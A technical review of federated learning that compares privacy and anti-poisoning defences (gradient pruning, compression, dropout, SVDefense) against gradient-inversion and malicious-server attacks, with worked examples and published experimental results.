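# Defences for federated learning compared by attack surface: what each protects and where each fails

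## How federated learning works and where it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change in the model, called an update. The server averages the updates into a new shared model and sends it back to the parties. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) with phones in mind, and called the participants clients. Google has since used it to predict the next word on Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), Daly, Xiao and colleagues report that other groups have built systems that train on the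 medical records of several hospitals or the financial data of several banks.

Federated learning is meant to protect privacy because an update carries less information than the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update can never carry more information than the data, but conceded in a footnote that it can carry a great deal. If a model takes as its input a list of the words in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. The server also cannot check training data it never sees, so a dishonest client can send an update that corrupts the model for everyone.

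### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server holds a model with parameters w. It picks a random fraction C of its K clients and sends them w. Client k, which holds nₖ training examples, divides them into batches of size B and goes through all of them E times. For each batch it computes the gradient (one number per parameter, the slope of the model's error in that parameter) and moves the parameters a small step against it. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The client ends up with parameters wₖ of its own and returns them. The server then takes the weighted average

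w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where the sum runs over the clients in the round and n is the number of examples they hold together. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and if they return the values 2, 1 and 3 for some parameter, the shared model gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.3. It makes no difference whether a client sends wₖ or the change wₖ − w, since the server knows w and can convert between them.

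If every client takes a single step on all its data at once, the change is −η times the client's gradient. McMahan and colleagues call this special case federated SGD, after stochastic gradient descent. Letting clients take many steps before they report saves communication, which was the scarce resource because McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, federated averaging reached 85% accuracy in 2,000 rounds. Ordinary training on the pooled data took 197,500 steps to reach 86%, and in a federated system each of those steps would have required a round. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) still counted federated averaging and its variants among the most popular algorithms in use. Taking many local steps also makes an update harder for an attacker to work backwards from, because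 the update is then a sum of gradients computed at different points instead of a single gradient.

Clients' data are rarely alike, which slows training. In one of McMahan and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the model took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each client held an equal, random share of the images, and 229 rounds when most clients held images of only two of the ten digits. Honest updates from such clients differ considerably, which causes problems for any defence that looks for outliers.

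### Institutions and phones as clients

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations. The server can address each one by name, nearly all of them are available nearly all the time, and each may take part in every round. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other devices, drawn from a population of a million to ten billion. Each round uses 50 to 5,000 of them, and training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least 5% of the devices in a round are expected to fail or disconnect before they finish, and a given device will probably take part in a task only once.

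An attack can be serious in one setting and negligible in the other. In a federation of two hospitals, a hospital that knows the weights can subtract its own contribution from the average and recover the other's update exactly, whatever the server does to hide it. A phone among 5,000 learns far less this way, and if all updates are weighted equally, its own makes up one five-thousandth of the average. However, each hospital knows who its partner is, while an operator with millions of phones on its network knows very little about who holds them.

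Google has begun to move away from this architecture. In the system that Daly and colleagues described in 2026, now in production for Gboard, devices upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and all the training happens on the server. Only programs named in a published policy can decrypt the data. These programs run in trusted execution environments, server hardware that hides its memory from whoever operates the machine and can prove which code it is running. Who can see an update then depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation has known limitations that affect its security. The rest of this analysis covers the design in which clients train locally.

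### The seven exposed points

Enthoven and Al-Ars (2020), in *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies*, surveyed the attacks and defences published by then and examined where in the system an insider could attack. They assumed that encryption protects all messages in transit, so only the server and the clients could be attackers. Under this assumption, the system has seven exposed points, three at the server and four at a client.

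| Attacker | Exposed point | What the attacker could do there | Open to a merely curious party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Choosing which models go to which clients | Send a specially built model to one client, or decide who takes part | No |
| Server | Seeing each client's update | Reconstruct that client's data | Yes |
| Server | Seeing the aggregate | Search the shared model for traces of training data | Yes |
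| Client | Seeing the aggregate | Search the shared model for other clients' data | Yes |
| Client | Choosing its training data | Mislabel examples, or plant a backdoor | No |
| Client | Altering its update | Send any numbers it likes | No |
| Client | Gaining weight in the averaging | Overstate how many examples it holds | No |

A curious server, also called "honest-but-curious", follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server also tampers with the training. Daly and colleagues explained in 2024 that the honest-but-curious assumption fits an attacker who can store and analyse everything that reaches the server but cannot deploy new code there. Kairouz and colleagues distinguish curious from malicious clients in the same way, except that a client sees only the models from the rounds in which it takes part. Another survey, *Threats to Federated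 Learning* (2020), divides the attacks by who carries them out: only clients poison the model, only the server reconstructs training inputs and labels, and both can attempt membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data.

A server that tampers with the model can reconstruct a client's data much more easily. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) studies a curious server, but an appendix lists what a malicious one could do. It could add a layer at the front of the network that reveals its input, which makes reconstruction nearly trivial. More subtly, it could swap two rows of parameters in the last layer, so that the client trains towards the wrong label and produces a larger and more revealing gradient. To rule out such changes, the client or someone it trusts would have to vet every model the server sends.

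The aggregated model can leak training data even if no one sees an individual update, because trained networks memorise some of their data. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Privacy attacks in federated learning* (2024), a UK government article, shows original images beside the matching ones that Haim and colleagues extracted from a trained model.

A client can exploit the averaging formula because each client reports its own number of examples, nₖ. If ten clients have 100 examples each, each has a weight of 10%. If one of them falsely claims 9,100, the total rises to 10,000 and its weight to 91%. An attacker can get a similar effect by joining under several identities, which is known as a sybil attack. Poisoning the training data is the client's weakest option. Enthoven and Al-Ars observe that a client can achieve anything data poisoning can by altering its update directly, because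 no one else sees the data.

### Why an update leaks

A client's update can contain enough information to recover a training input. A neuron in a linear (or fully connected) layer computes z = a·x + b, where x is the input, a holds the weights and b is the bias. Training computes δ, the rate at which the model's error changes with z. Since z changes by xᵢ for each unit change in aᵢ, the chain rule gives a gradient of δ·x for the weights. The gradient for the bias is δ. The client's update contains both gradients, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns x.

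If x = (2, −1, 3) and δ = 0.5, the weight gradient is (1, −0.5, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. An attacker who sees only these four numbers can recover x by dividing the first three by the fourth. If x holds the pixels of a photograph, the attacker now has the photograph. The attacker doesn't need the label, the current weights or the learning rate η. After one step of federated SGD, the client's weights have changed by −η·δ·x and its bias by −η·δ, so η cancels in the division.

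Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) warned in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that an earlier scheme for collaborative training could leak local data to a curious server, and proved this for a single neuron or linear layer. Geiping and colleagues extended the proof to a fully connected layer anywhere in the network, showing that an attacker can compute the layer's input provided δ is nonzero for at least one of its neurons. Many image classifiers end in such a layer, so their updates reveal at least the features that the earlier layers extracted from the image.

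The division recovers the input exactly when there is only one example. For a batch, as *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) sets out, the gradient is the average over all the examples. Suppose we add a second input, (4, 3, 1), also with δ = 0.5. The averaged weight gradient is (1.5, 0.5, 1) and the averaged bias gradient is 0.5. Division gives (3, 1, 2), which is the midpoint of the two inputs, so neither is recovered. This averaging gives only limited protection. A layer with many neurons yields many different mixtures of the same inputs, which an attacker can try to separate. And if a neuron responds to only one example in the batch, δ is zero for all the others and the division returns that example exactly.

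### Gradient inversion by matching

Image models rarely begin with a fully connected layer, so the formula seldom reaches the pixels. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced it with a search. The attacker knows the model and has the client's gradient g. They make up a random input x′ and a random label y′, compute the gradient g(x′, y′) that this made-up example would have produced on the same model, and measure how far it lies from g. Then they adjust x′ and y′ to shrink the distance, and repeat:

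minimise over x′ and y′: ‖g(x′, y′) − g‖²

Reconstructing training data from an update is called gradient inversion. One method is to adjust a made-up example while keeping the model's parameters fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. As the made-up example's gradient approaches the real one, the made-up example tends to approach the real example.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the search recovered single images with only a few stray pixels, and sentences almost word for word after about 30 steps. Larger batches took more steps. However, the test conditions favoured the attacker. The networks had random, untrained weights, and because the search needs second derivatives, the image network used smooth sigmoid activations instead of the usual ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

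Two refinements followed within a year. *iDLG* (2020) showed how to read the label off directly. With the usual loss for classification, δ at the output is negative for the correct class and positive for every other class. In the last layer, the correct class's row of the gradient therefore points the opposite way from all the other rows, and the attacker can pick it out and search for x′ alone. Geiping and colleagues changed the measure of distance. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has got, while its direction carries the information about the input. So they matched directions:

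minimise over x′: 1 − ⟨g(x′), g⟩ / (‖g(x′)‖ · ‖g‖) + α · TV(x′)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Total variation (TV) measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, so the last term steers the search away from images that look like static. The weight α sets how strongly it does this. This version worked on trained ReLU networks, but that doesn't establish how well such attacks work against modern models in realistic use.

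### Seven families of defence and the 2020 ratings

Enthoven and Al-Ars sort the defences into seven families. With gradient subsetting, a client sends only some entries of its update. Compression encodes the update less precisely, for instance with fewer bits per number. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so the same data can produce different updates. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to provably limit how much any one record or client can change the output. Secure multiparty computation lets the parties compute the sum of the updates together without revealing any single update to the server. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up updates that it cannot read. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule, such as a median, whose result a few extreme updates cannot change much.

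They then rated each family at each exposed point. A plus means the defence is reliably effective. A tilde means it has limited effectiveness, in that the attacker has to take extra steps or cannot count on the result. A minus means it does nothing or an attacker can trivially get around it.

| Defence | Server chooses models and clients | Server sees each update | Server sees aggregate | Client sees aggregate | Client chooses data | Client alters update | Client gains weight |
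|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient subsetting | − | + | ~ | − | − | − | − |
| Compression | ~ | ~ | − | ~ | − | − | − |
| Dropout | − | ~ | − | ~ | − | ~ | ~ |
| Differential privacy | − | + | ~ | ~ | − | − | − |
| Secure multiparty computation | − | + | − | ~ | − | − | ~ |
| Homomorphic encryption | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Robust aggregation | − | − | − | − | + | + | + |

No row has a plus in every column, and Enthoven and Al-Ars conclude that no single defence is enough. Homomorphic encryption and robust aggregation would together cover six of the seven columns, but robust aggregation requires the server to compare updates, and encryption stops the server from reading them. No defence has a plus in the remaining column, a client who sees the aggregate, even though every client in the basic scheme receives the shared model.

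These ratings are best taken as claims to be tested. Enthoven and Al-Ars derived them from the literature and ran no experiments, and their text does not always support them. They give subsetting a plus where the server sees each update, yet they write that recent studies show attackers can still infer reliable information from the rest of the update. Differential privacy also gets a plus at that point, although they describe a version that adds the noise at the server, after the server has received the raw update. The plus can hold at that point only if the client adds the noise.

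Their second matrix rates the same defences against eight named attacks, and several come out worse. The two attacks worked through above, division in a linear layer and gradient matching, both exploit the server's view of a single client's update. The ratings ought therefore to agree with that column of the first matrix. For some defences they do not:

| Defence | First matrix: server sees each update | Second matrix: linear-layer attack | Second matrix: gradient matching |
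|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient subsetting | + | ~ | ~ |
| Compression | ~ | − | − |
| Dropout | ~ | − | − |
| Differential privacy | + | depends on context | + |
| Secure multiparty computation | + | ~ | ~ |
| Homomorphic encryption | + | + | + |
| Robust aggregation | − | − | − |

For differential privacy, the context is the amount of noise. Too much stops the model from learning, and too little lets the attack succeed. The lower rating for secure multiparty computation is unexplained. It may be because a sum of updates is itself the gradient of a larger batch, which an attacker can still try to invert. The disagreement goes the other way for dropout, which gets a minus where the server sees the aggregate and a plus against model inversion. In model inversion, an attacker combines access to a trained model with known facts about a person, such as age, gender and the model's output for that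 person, to infer a private fact that is missing.

### What proofs, attacks and failed attacks can show

Enthoven and Al-Ars remark at the end of their survey that some of these defences come with a mathematical proof, while others have only held up against a particular attack. A proof covers every attack that satisfies its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but no others. For example, Daly and colleagues made clear in 2024 that Google's formal privacy guarantees for its earlier Gboard models assume that the server honestly adds the noise; they give no protection against a server that skips this step. A proof may also cover less than a user cares about. Proving that the server learns only the sum of the updates does not prove that the sum reveals nothing about a particular person.

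A successful attack shows that a defence can fail under the test conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. That is why it matters that Zhu and colleagues used untrained networks in their experiments.

A failed attack is the weakest evidence that data is protected, because the attack may have been a poor one. Geiping and colleagues tested an older search, which matches gradients by squared distance, against a trained ResNet, a common type of deep image network. They scored the reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher means closer to the original. The older search averaged 6.90, which they call a complete failure, while their own attack averaged 13.95 on the same network and produced recognisable pictures. Anyone who had tried only the older search could have concluded that trained deep networks protect their users' images. On a small untrained network,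 however, the newer attack did worse, averaging 18.00 against 46.25 for the older one. Stopping a static attack, one built without the defence in mind, is an easy test for a defence. Surviving an adaptive attack, whose designers know the defence and try to get around it, is stronger evidence but still not proof.

Deployed systems show that a defence can run at scale with overhead that operators accept. But a lack of detected attacks is poor evidence of privacy, because an attacker who only reads what the protocol delivers changes nothing in the system. Enthoven and Al-Ars judge such attacks generally impossible to detect.

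## Experiments on sending less: gradient subsetting, compression and dropout

Engineers devised gradient subsetting, compression and dropout to save bandwidth or train better models, so any privacy they give is a by-product. None of them has a proven limit on what an attacker can learn. The evidence for each therefore comes from experiments, and the results depend mostly on whether the attacker accounts for the defence.

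### How each technique changes the update

In gradient subsetting, also called pruning or sparsification, the client keeps only some entries of its update and sets the rest to zero. It usually keeps the largest entries, which change the model most, but it can also choose at random. A pruning ratio of 90% keeps one entry in ten. Some schemes store the omitted entries and add them to the next update, which helps accuracy but means that part of the withheld information reaches the server one round later.

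Quantization compresses an update by using fewer bits per number. Its extreme form keeps only the sign, which shrinks a 32-bit number to one bit. Low-rank compression approximates a layer's update matrix with a product of thin matrices. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, but a rank-16 approximation needs only 16,400 numbers. A client can also use a learned encoder, a neural network that turns the update into a short code for the server to decode.

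Dropout acts earlier, during local training. For each example, the client sets a randomly chosen fraction p of a layer's outputs to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the average output the same. Each training step therefore uses a different thinned-out network, and the model relies less on any single neuron. The server knows p because it is part of the model's design, but it doesn't know the masks, which determine which outputs are set to zero.

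The linear layer from the previous section shows how much a subset of the gradients can reveal. Its input was (2, −1, 3), its weight gradient (1, −0.5, 1.5) and its bias gradient 0.5. Suppose the client sends only the largest weight gradient and the bias gradient. The server divides 1.5 by 0.5 and recovers the third input, 3, exactly, while the other two stay hidden. If the client withholds the bias gradient and sends the two largest weight gradients, 1 and 1.5, the server still learns that the third input is 1.5 times the first.

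Sign-only compression turns the same gradient into (+, −, +), with a plus for the bias. The server learns which inputs are positive, but not their magnitudes. However, the method in *iDLG* for inferring an example's label needs only the directions of the gradient rows in the last layer, which the signs preserve.

Low-rank compression protects this layer less well. For a single example, the weight gradient of a fully connected layer is a column of δ values multiplied by the row of inputs. That matrix has rank one, so even compression to rank one reproduces it exactly. One of the thin matrices the client sends is then the input, up to a scaling factor. For a batch of B examples, the rank is at most B.

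Dropout can undo the protection that a batch gives. If it switches the neuron off for the second input in the earlier batch of two, the division returns the first input exactly instead of the midpoint. In *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage*, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022) cite an experiment by Enthoven and Al-Ars in which dropout after the first fully connected layer made this kind of attack more successful on larger batches. Scheliga and colleagues add that using a model without bias terms easily avoids the attack.

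### Pruning against an attack not built for it

Zhu and colleagues also suggested pruning gradients as a defence against their gradient-matching attack. In their tests, removing more than 70% of the entries made the recovered images unrecognisable. Huang, Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with Geiping and colleagues' stronger attack in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021).

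Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker, either an eavesdropper or a curious server, trying to reconstruct 50 CIFAR-10 images from the updates of a ResNet-18. They also gave the attacker the labels and the batch normalization statistics, neither of which clients have to share. These statistics are the means and variances that the network uses to rescale each layer's values for the current batch, and they let the attacker rescale its candidate images in exactly the same way. The researchers scored the results with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, on which a higher number means less leakage.

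| Entries removed | Test accuracy | LPIPS, single image | LPIPS, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 93.0% | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Removing 70% of the gradient entries made almost no difference to the attack, and the reconstructed images were still recognisable when 90% were removed. Huang and colleagues concluded that stopping the attack may require removing at least 99.9% of entries, which lowered accuracy by about ten points. Some clients are also more exposed than the averages suggest. At 90%, the best single-image reconstruction scored 0.14, closer to its original than the average reconstruction with no defence. Inverting one batch took about 15 minutes on one graphics card with or without pruning.

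Huang and colleagues found a defence that lost less accuracy by combining 90% pruning with InstaHide. InstaHide blends each training image with several others and flips the signs of random pixels. At a batch size of 32, the combination made the reconstructions almost unrecognisable and reduced accuracy by about seven points. Withholding the batch normalization statistics from the attacker also helped. Without them, the attack could not produce a recognisable copy of a single high-resolution photograph, even from an unpruned gradient.

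The 99.9% figure is thus based on a pessimistic assumption about what the attacker knows of the client's data. Pruning may still protect less well than the figure suggests, because an attacker can also exploit knowledge of the defence.

### Attackers who copy the defence

*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) compares a static attacker with an adaptive one. Both only observe, as a curious server or an eavesdropper could, and they try to infer a property of the client's data rather than reconstruct it. In the main test, the model predicts income from census records with the gender column removed. Each batch holds 16 records of people of the same gender, and the attacker must infer which gender.

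Both attackers hold 1,000 similar records of their own. They draw batches from these, compute each batch's gradient on the current model, and train a classifier to predict gender from the gradient. The adaptive attacker also applies the client's defence to their own gradients before training the classifier.

Li and colleagues measure success by the attacker's advantage,

advantage = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

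where s is the attacker's success rate and s₀ is the rate of someone who always guesses the commoner answer. If guessing works 60% of the time and the attack 90%, the advantage is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Zero means that the gradient was no help.

Without a defence, the attacker's advantage was 0.94. Pruning 99% of the entries cut the static attacker's advantage to zero but the adaptive attacker's only to 0.78. Sign-only updates offered the best trade-off of the five defences tested against the static attacker, with no loss in the model's performance, but failed against the adaptive attacker. Only differential privacy brought the adaptive attacker's advantage close to zero, but it made the model less accurate.

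Li and colleagues explain the failures with Fano's inequality, a theorem about guessing. Let a be a secret with m possible values, where m is more than two, and let g̃ be the update that the client sends. Measured in bits,

P(wrong guess) ≥ (H(a) − I(a; g̃) − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

H(a) is the attacker's uncertainty about the secret before seeing the update. I(a; g̃) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which the update reduces that uncertainty. Suppose the secret is which of 17 equally likely people supplied the data, so H(a) is 4.09 bits. If the update reveals one bit about who it was, the attacker guesses wrong at least (4.09 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 52% of the time.

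To force an attacker to make errors, a defence has to reduce the mutual information between the shared gradient and what the attacker wants to infer. Pruning and sign-only compression shorten the message, but a shorter message can still carry that information. The gradient of Li and colleagues' speech model has 67,716 entries. Pruning 99% of them leaves 677, or over 21,000 bits at 32 bits each, and an attacker needs only about four bits to pick one person out of 17.

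Larger batches didn't protect the secret property either. In these tests every record in a batch shared the property, so averaging over more records cancelled out everything else and made it easier to detect. Larger batches do make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct individual images.

Copying the defence works for image reconstruction too. *SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) tested this with a curious server and images of handwritten digits. Against 90% pruning, Geiping and colleagues' search reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 12.9 decibels. The ratio rose to 36.1 decibels when Luo and colleagues pruned the made-up gradient in the same places before comparing it with the real one. The server can usually do this without inside information, because it can identify the entries the client removed by the zeros in the update.

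More selective pruning fared no better. The same technique raised the ratio from 10.8 to 38.7 decibels against Soteria, which removes chosen entries from the fully connected layers, and from 9.7 to 35.6 decibels against Dual Gradient Pruning, which removes the smallest 75% and largest 5% of entries.

Digits are easier to reconstruct than the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, on which the adaptive attack reached 19.3 decibels against pruning and 23.9 against no defence. Pruning therefore reduced the quality of the reconstructions somewhat, but the conditions favoured the attacker because the test used one image, one training step and the first round of training. Together, these results contradict the plus that Enthoven and Al-Ars gave subsetting where the server sees each update, and better fit the tilde in their second matrix, which stands for limited effectiveness.

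A curious server can learn even more from a sequence of updates. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots that learn to move around by trial and error and send the server a gradient for every step. The attacker uses recordings from similar tasks to train a network that turns a series of gradients into camera images and actions. In unfamiliar surroundings, the network recovered the actions almost perfectly and the images at 18.8 decibels, in under five milliseconds per frame.

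Successive frames show much the same room, so one gradient may reveal what the previous one did not. After testing common defences, Bhujel and colleagues suggest that protecting such a stream may require defences designed for whole sequences. They also note that clients that combine several training steps into one update may leak less of the structure shared across frames.

### Low-rank updates as a deliberate defence

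Luo and colleagues concluded from the failure of pruning that a defence should change every entry of the update, and do so irreversibly. Their own defence, SVDefense, is a form of low-rank compression. Singular value decomposition writes a layer's update as a sum of rank-one patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. The client keeps the strongest k patterns, where k is the smallest number for which

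(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) > T

and discards the rest. With strengths 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold T of 0.8, the first pattern accounts for 9/14 = 0.64 of the total and the first two for 13/14 = 0.93, so the client drops only the third. Luo and colleagues had found that clients whose data come mostly from a few classes are easier to attack. SVDefense therefore gives these clients a lower threshold, which removes more of their update.

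In the CIFAR-10 test where the attack reached 19.3 decibels against pruning, it reached 12.5 against SVDefense. Luo and colleagues also tried ROG, an attack that searches through a compact representation of images and then cleans up the result with a generative network. On ImageNet photographs, ROG reached 17.2 decibels with no defence, 16.4 with pruning and 10.9 with SVDefense. SVDefense did not reduce accuracy. In spoken keyword recognition, the defended model reached 79.9% and the undefended one 78.0%. Communication time fell by 24% to 49%, depending on the task.

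This is the best result for any compression method here, but there is little evidence that it withstands an adaptive attacker. Luo and colleagues ran only one such attack, in which the attacker holds data from the same distribution as the client's, compresses the resulting gradients with SVDefense, and trains a network to reconstruct images from them. The attack reached 14.3 decibels, lower than against the four other defences in that comparison but higher than the ordinary search had reached.

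Luo and colleagues call such an attacker impractical because someone who already had similar data would have little reason to attack. This argument is not very convincing, since an attacker with a public collection of faces may still want to see a particular client's face. Li and colleagues' attackers also succeeded with only 1,000 similar records.

In a fully connected layer, the gradient from a single example has only one pattern of nonzero strength (rank one), so the truncation returns it unchanged. The image networks that Luo and colleagues tested start with layers whose gradients add up contributions from many parts of the picture and so have higher rank. A model that feeds a patient's record straight into a fully connected layer would not have this protection, at least for an update computed from one record.

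### A server that rewrites the weights

In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume a malicious server can set the weights and biases but cannot alter the architecture, a change clients would probably notice.

The server picks an existing fully connected layer and gives all its neurons identical weights but staggered biases, so that different examples in the batch activate different neurons. Where the server can isolate a single example's contribution, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives that example's input to the layer. The server must then reconstruct the original image from this input, even though earlier layers have discarded information. It uses the Lasso, which looks for the simplest signal that fits the measurements when there are too few to determine the signal uniquely. This suits photographs because they can be described compactly.

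On undefended batches of 32 ImageNet photographs, reconstructions from Gong and colleagues' attack averaged 104.9 decibels, which is practically a perfect copy. An older attack, Robbing the Fed, reached 16.6 when it also could not change the model's architecture. With 256 images per batch, Gong and colleagues' attack still averaged 41.6.

They then had the clients compress their gradients. In a small convolutional network, their attack's signal-to-noise ratio was on average five times that of Robbing the Fed under quantization and three times under sparsification. In a fully connected network the gains were much smaller, at 1.35 and 1.12 times. These ratios compare how well the two attacks cope with compression, not how much compression a client would need. Compression did help somewhat, since reconstructions got worse as clients sent fewer bits or fewer entries. The help is probably limited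 because each surviving weight gradient still gives an exact value, as in the worked example, and the Lasso tolerates missing measurements.

### Dropout and the missing masks

Zheng's *Dropout against Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2021) reported that dropout alone could keep an attacker from recovering images. Zheng inserted a dropout layer before the classifier of LeNet-5, a small image network, and ran the *iDLG* attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker had the client's gradient but did not account for the dropout. After 5,800 iterations, the root-mean-square error of the reconstructions was 0.533 without dropout and 0.612 with a dropout rate of 0.5.

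That is a small difference, and the error didn't rise steadily. Between the two endpoints, it fell from 0.598 to 0.584 before rising again. The baseline is also suspicious. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a plain mid-grey rectangle is never wrong by more than 0.5 at any pixel, so the attack was already failing on average before Zheng added the defence. Zheng writes that dropout is not a final solution, that some of the image can remain recoverable at high dropout rates, and that the attacker can still read the label.

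Scheliga and colleagues first found a much stronger protective effect from dropout, then showed how to defeat it. They scored attacks by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a dropout rate of 0.25 cut the score of Geiping and colleagues' attack from 0.87 to 0.01. The model's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 70.8%, so dropout appeared to protect privacy without reducing accuracy.

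The attack failed because the attacker and the client were computing gradients on different networks. Drawing new random masks at each step keeps changing the attacker's network, while switching dropout off keeps it fixed but still different from the client's. When Scheliga and colleagues gave the attacker the client's true masks, the score went back up to 0.93.

A real server doesn't have the masks, but it can search for them together with the data:

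minimise over x′, y′ and Ψ′: D( g(x′, y′, Ψ′), g )

Here g is the client's gradient, D is the distance between two gradients, and Ψ′ is the attacker's guess at the masks. True masks contain only zeros and ones, but the search lets each entry take any value in between, since forcing a choice at every step made it unstable. An extra penalty keeps the share of switched-off neurons close to the known rate p. This attacker is an ordinary curious server that knows the model's design. In these tests each update came from one training step on one image:

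| Network and images | Dropout rate | Older attack, no dropout | Older attack, with dropout | Attack that also searches for the masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.94 |

In two of the four rows, the attacker did better with dropout than without it. Scheliga and colleagues saw the same thing when the attacker knew the masks. They suggest this happens because dropout sets many gradient entries to zero, which leaves fewer to match.

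Dropout did weaken the attack in one part of the experiments. Each example in a batch has its own dropout masks, so the number of unknowns grows with the batch size. On the small vision transformer, similarity fell below 0.6 when the dropout rate was at least 0.5 and the batch held at least four images. At a rate of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this model was 67.0% accurate, which was 3.8 points below its best but still above its accuracy with no dropout. At 0.75, accuracy fell to 45.1%. A client training such a network could therefore make the attack harder with a modest loss of accuracy, though a similarity just under 0.6 only means the reconstruction is poorer and doesn't make the image safe.

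### Pruning and dropout in theory

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, tried to separate the strength of a defence from the weakness of an attack by proving bounds on the reconstruction error. Their theorems cover networks with one hidden layer of m neurons and random weights. With no defence, a known attack recovers a batch of B inputs, each with d values, with an error of at most about

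B · √(d / m)

A wider network leaks more, because each neuron gives the attacker another equation.

Under dropout, a network of m neurons behaves like one with (1 − p)m neurons, so the bound becomes B · √(d / ((1 − p)m)). The bound grows by a factor of 1.41 at a dropout rate of 0.5 and doubles at 0.75. Making the network four times as wide would cancel the doubling. In this setting, the attack provably still works despite dropout.

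No such bound exists for pruning. The attack's guarantee requires the surviving weights to look like random draws, and a client that keeps only the largest entries breaks this condition. Liu and colleagues instead proved a lower bound on any attacker's error, of about σ · √(d / ((1 − p̂)m)). Here p̂ reflects how much of the gradient's dependence on the data lay in the pruned entries, and σ is the amount of random noise in the gradient that the attacker sees. If a client prunes without adding noise, σ = 0 and the lower bound drops to zero. The theory therefore allows for pruning to protect better than dropout but doesn't prove that it does.

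Liu and colleagues then ran four attacks on a ResNet-18 and judged each defence by the attack that did best against it. Some of these attacks rely on a server that modifies the model. For batches of two images, the best attack had an error of 0.27 against both 99% pruning and heavy random noise, compared with 0.16 against light pruning. The model's final training loss was 1.02 with 99% pruning and about 1.9 with the noise. They therefore ranked pruning as the best defence for a given loss of usefulness.

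The client's choice of which entries to keep also mattered. With 90% of entries removed, the error was 0.26 when the client kept the largest ones and only 0.18 when it kept a random selection.

This ranking is hard to reconcile with the results of Li and colleagues and of Luo and colleagues. The attacker's goal explains part of the difference, since a gradient too sparse to reveal a picture can still reveal a person's gender. The choice of attacks probably explains more. Liu and colleagues judge a defence by the strongest of four attacks, which works only if one of the four is close to the best possible, and they acknowledge that they could not try everything. Their description of the four does not include pruning the made-up gradient in the same places as the real one, a step that gained Luo and colleagues more than 20 decibels.

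### Why none of the three stops poisoning

Clients apply all three techniques on their own devices, so the techniques cannot stop a client that wants to corrupt the model. If a client trains on mislabelled images and then prunes its update as the protocol prescribes, the remaining entries are the ones that push the model hardest towards the wrong labels. A client that alters its update directly only has to put the false numbers into the expected format. Compression also does not affect the number of examples a client claims to hold, which the client sends separately.

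Dropout is weaker still, because a malicious client can leave it out and the server cannot check. Enthoven and Al-Ars gave dropout tildes against altered updates and against gaining weight in the averaging, but these ratings seem hard to justify.

SVDefense gives a dishonest client a new way to gain influence. Its server assigns more weight to clients whose data look evenly spread across the classes, judging this by an entropy figure that each client sends with its update. A client can increase its weight by exaggerating this figure, just as it can by exaggerating its number of examples.

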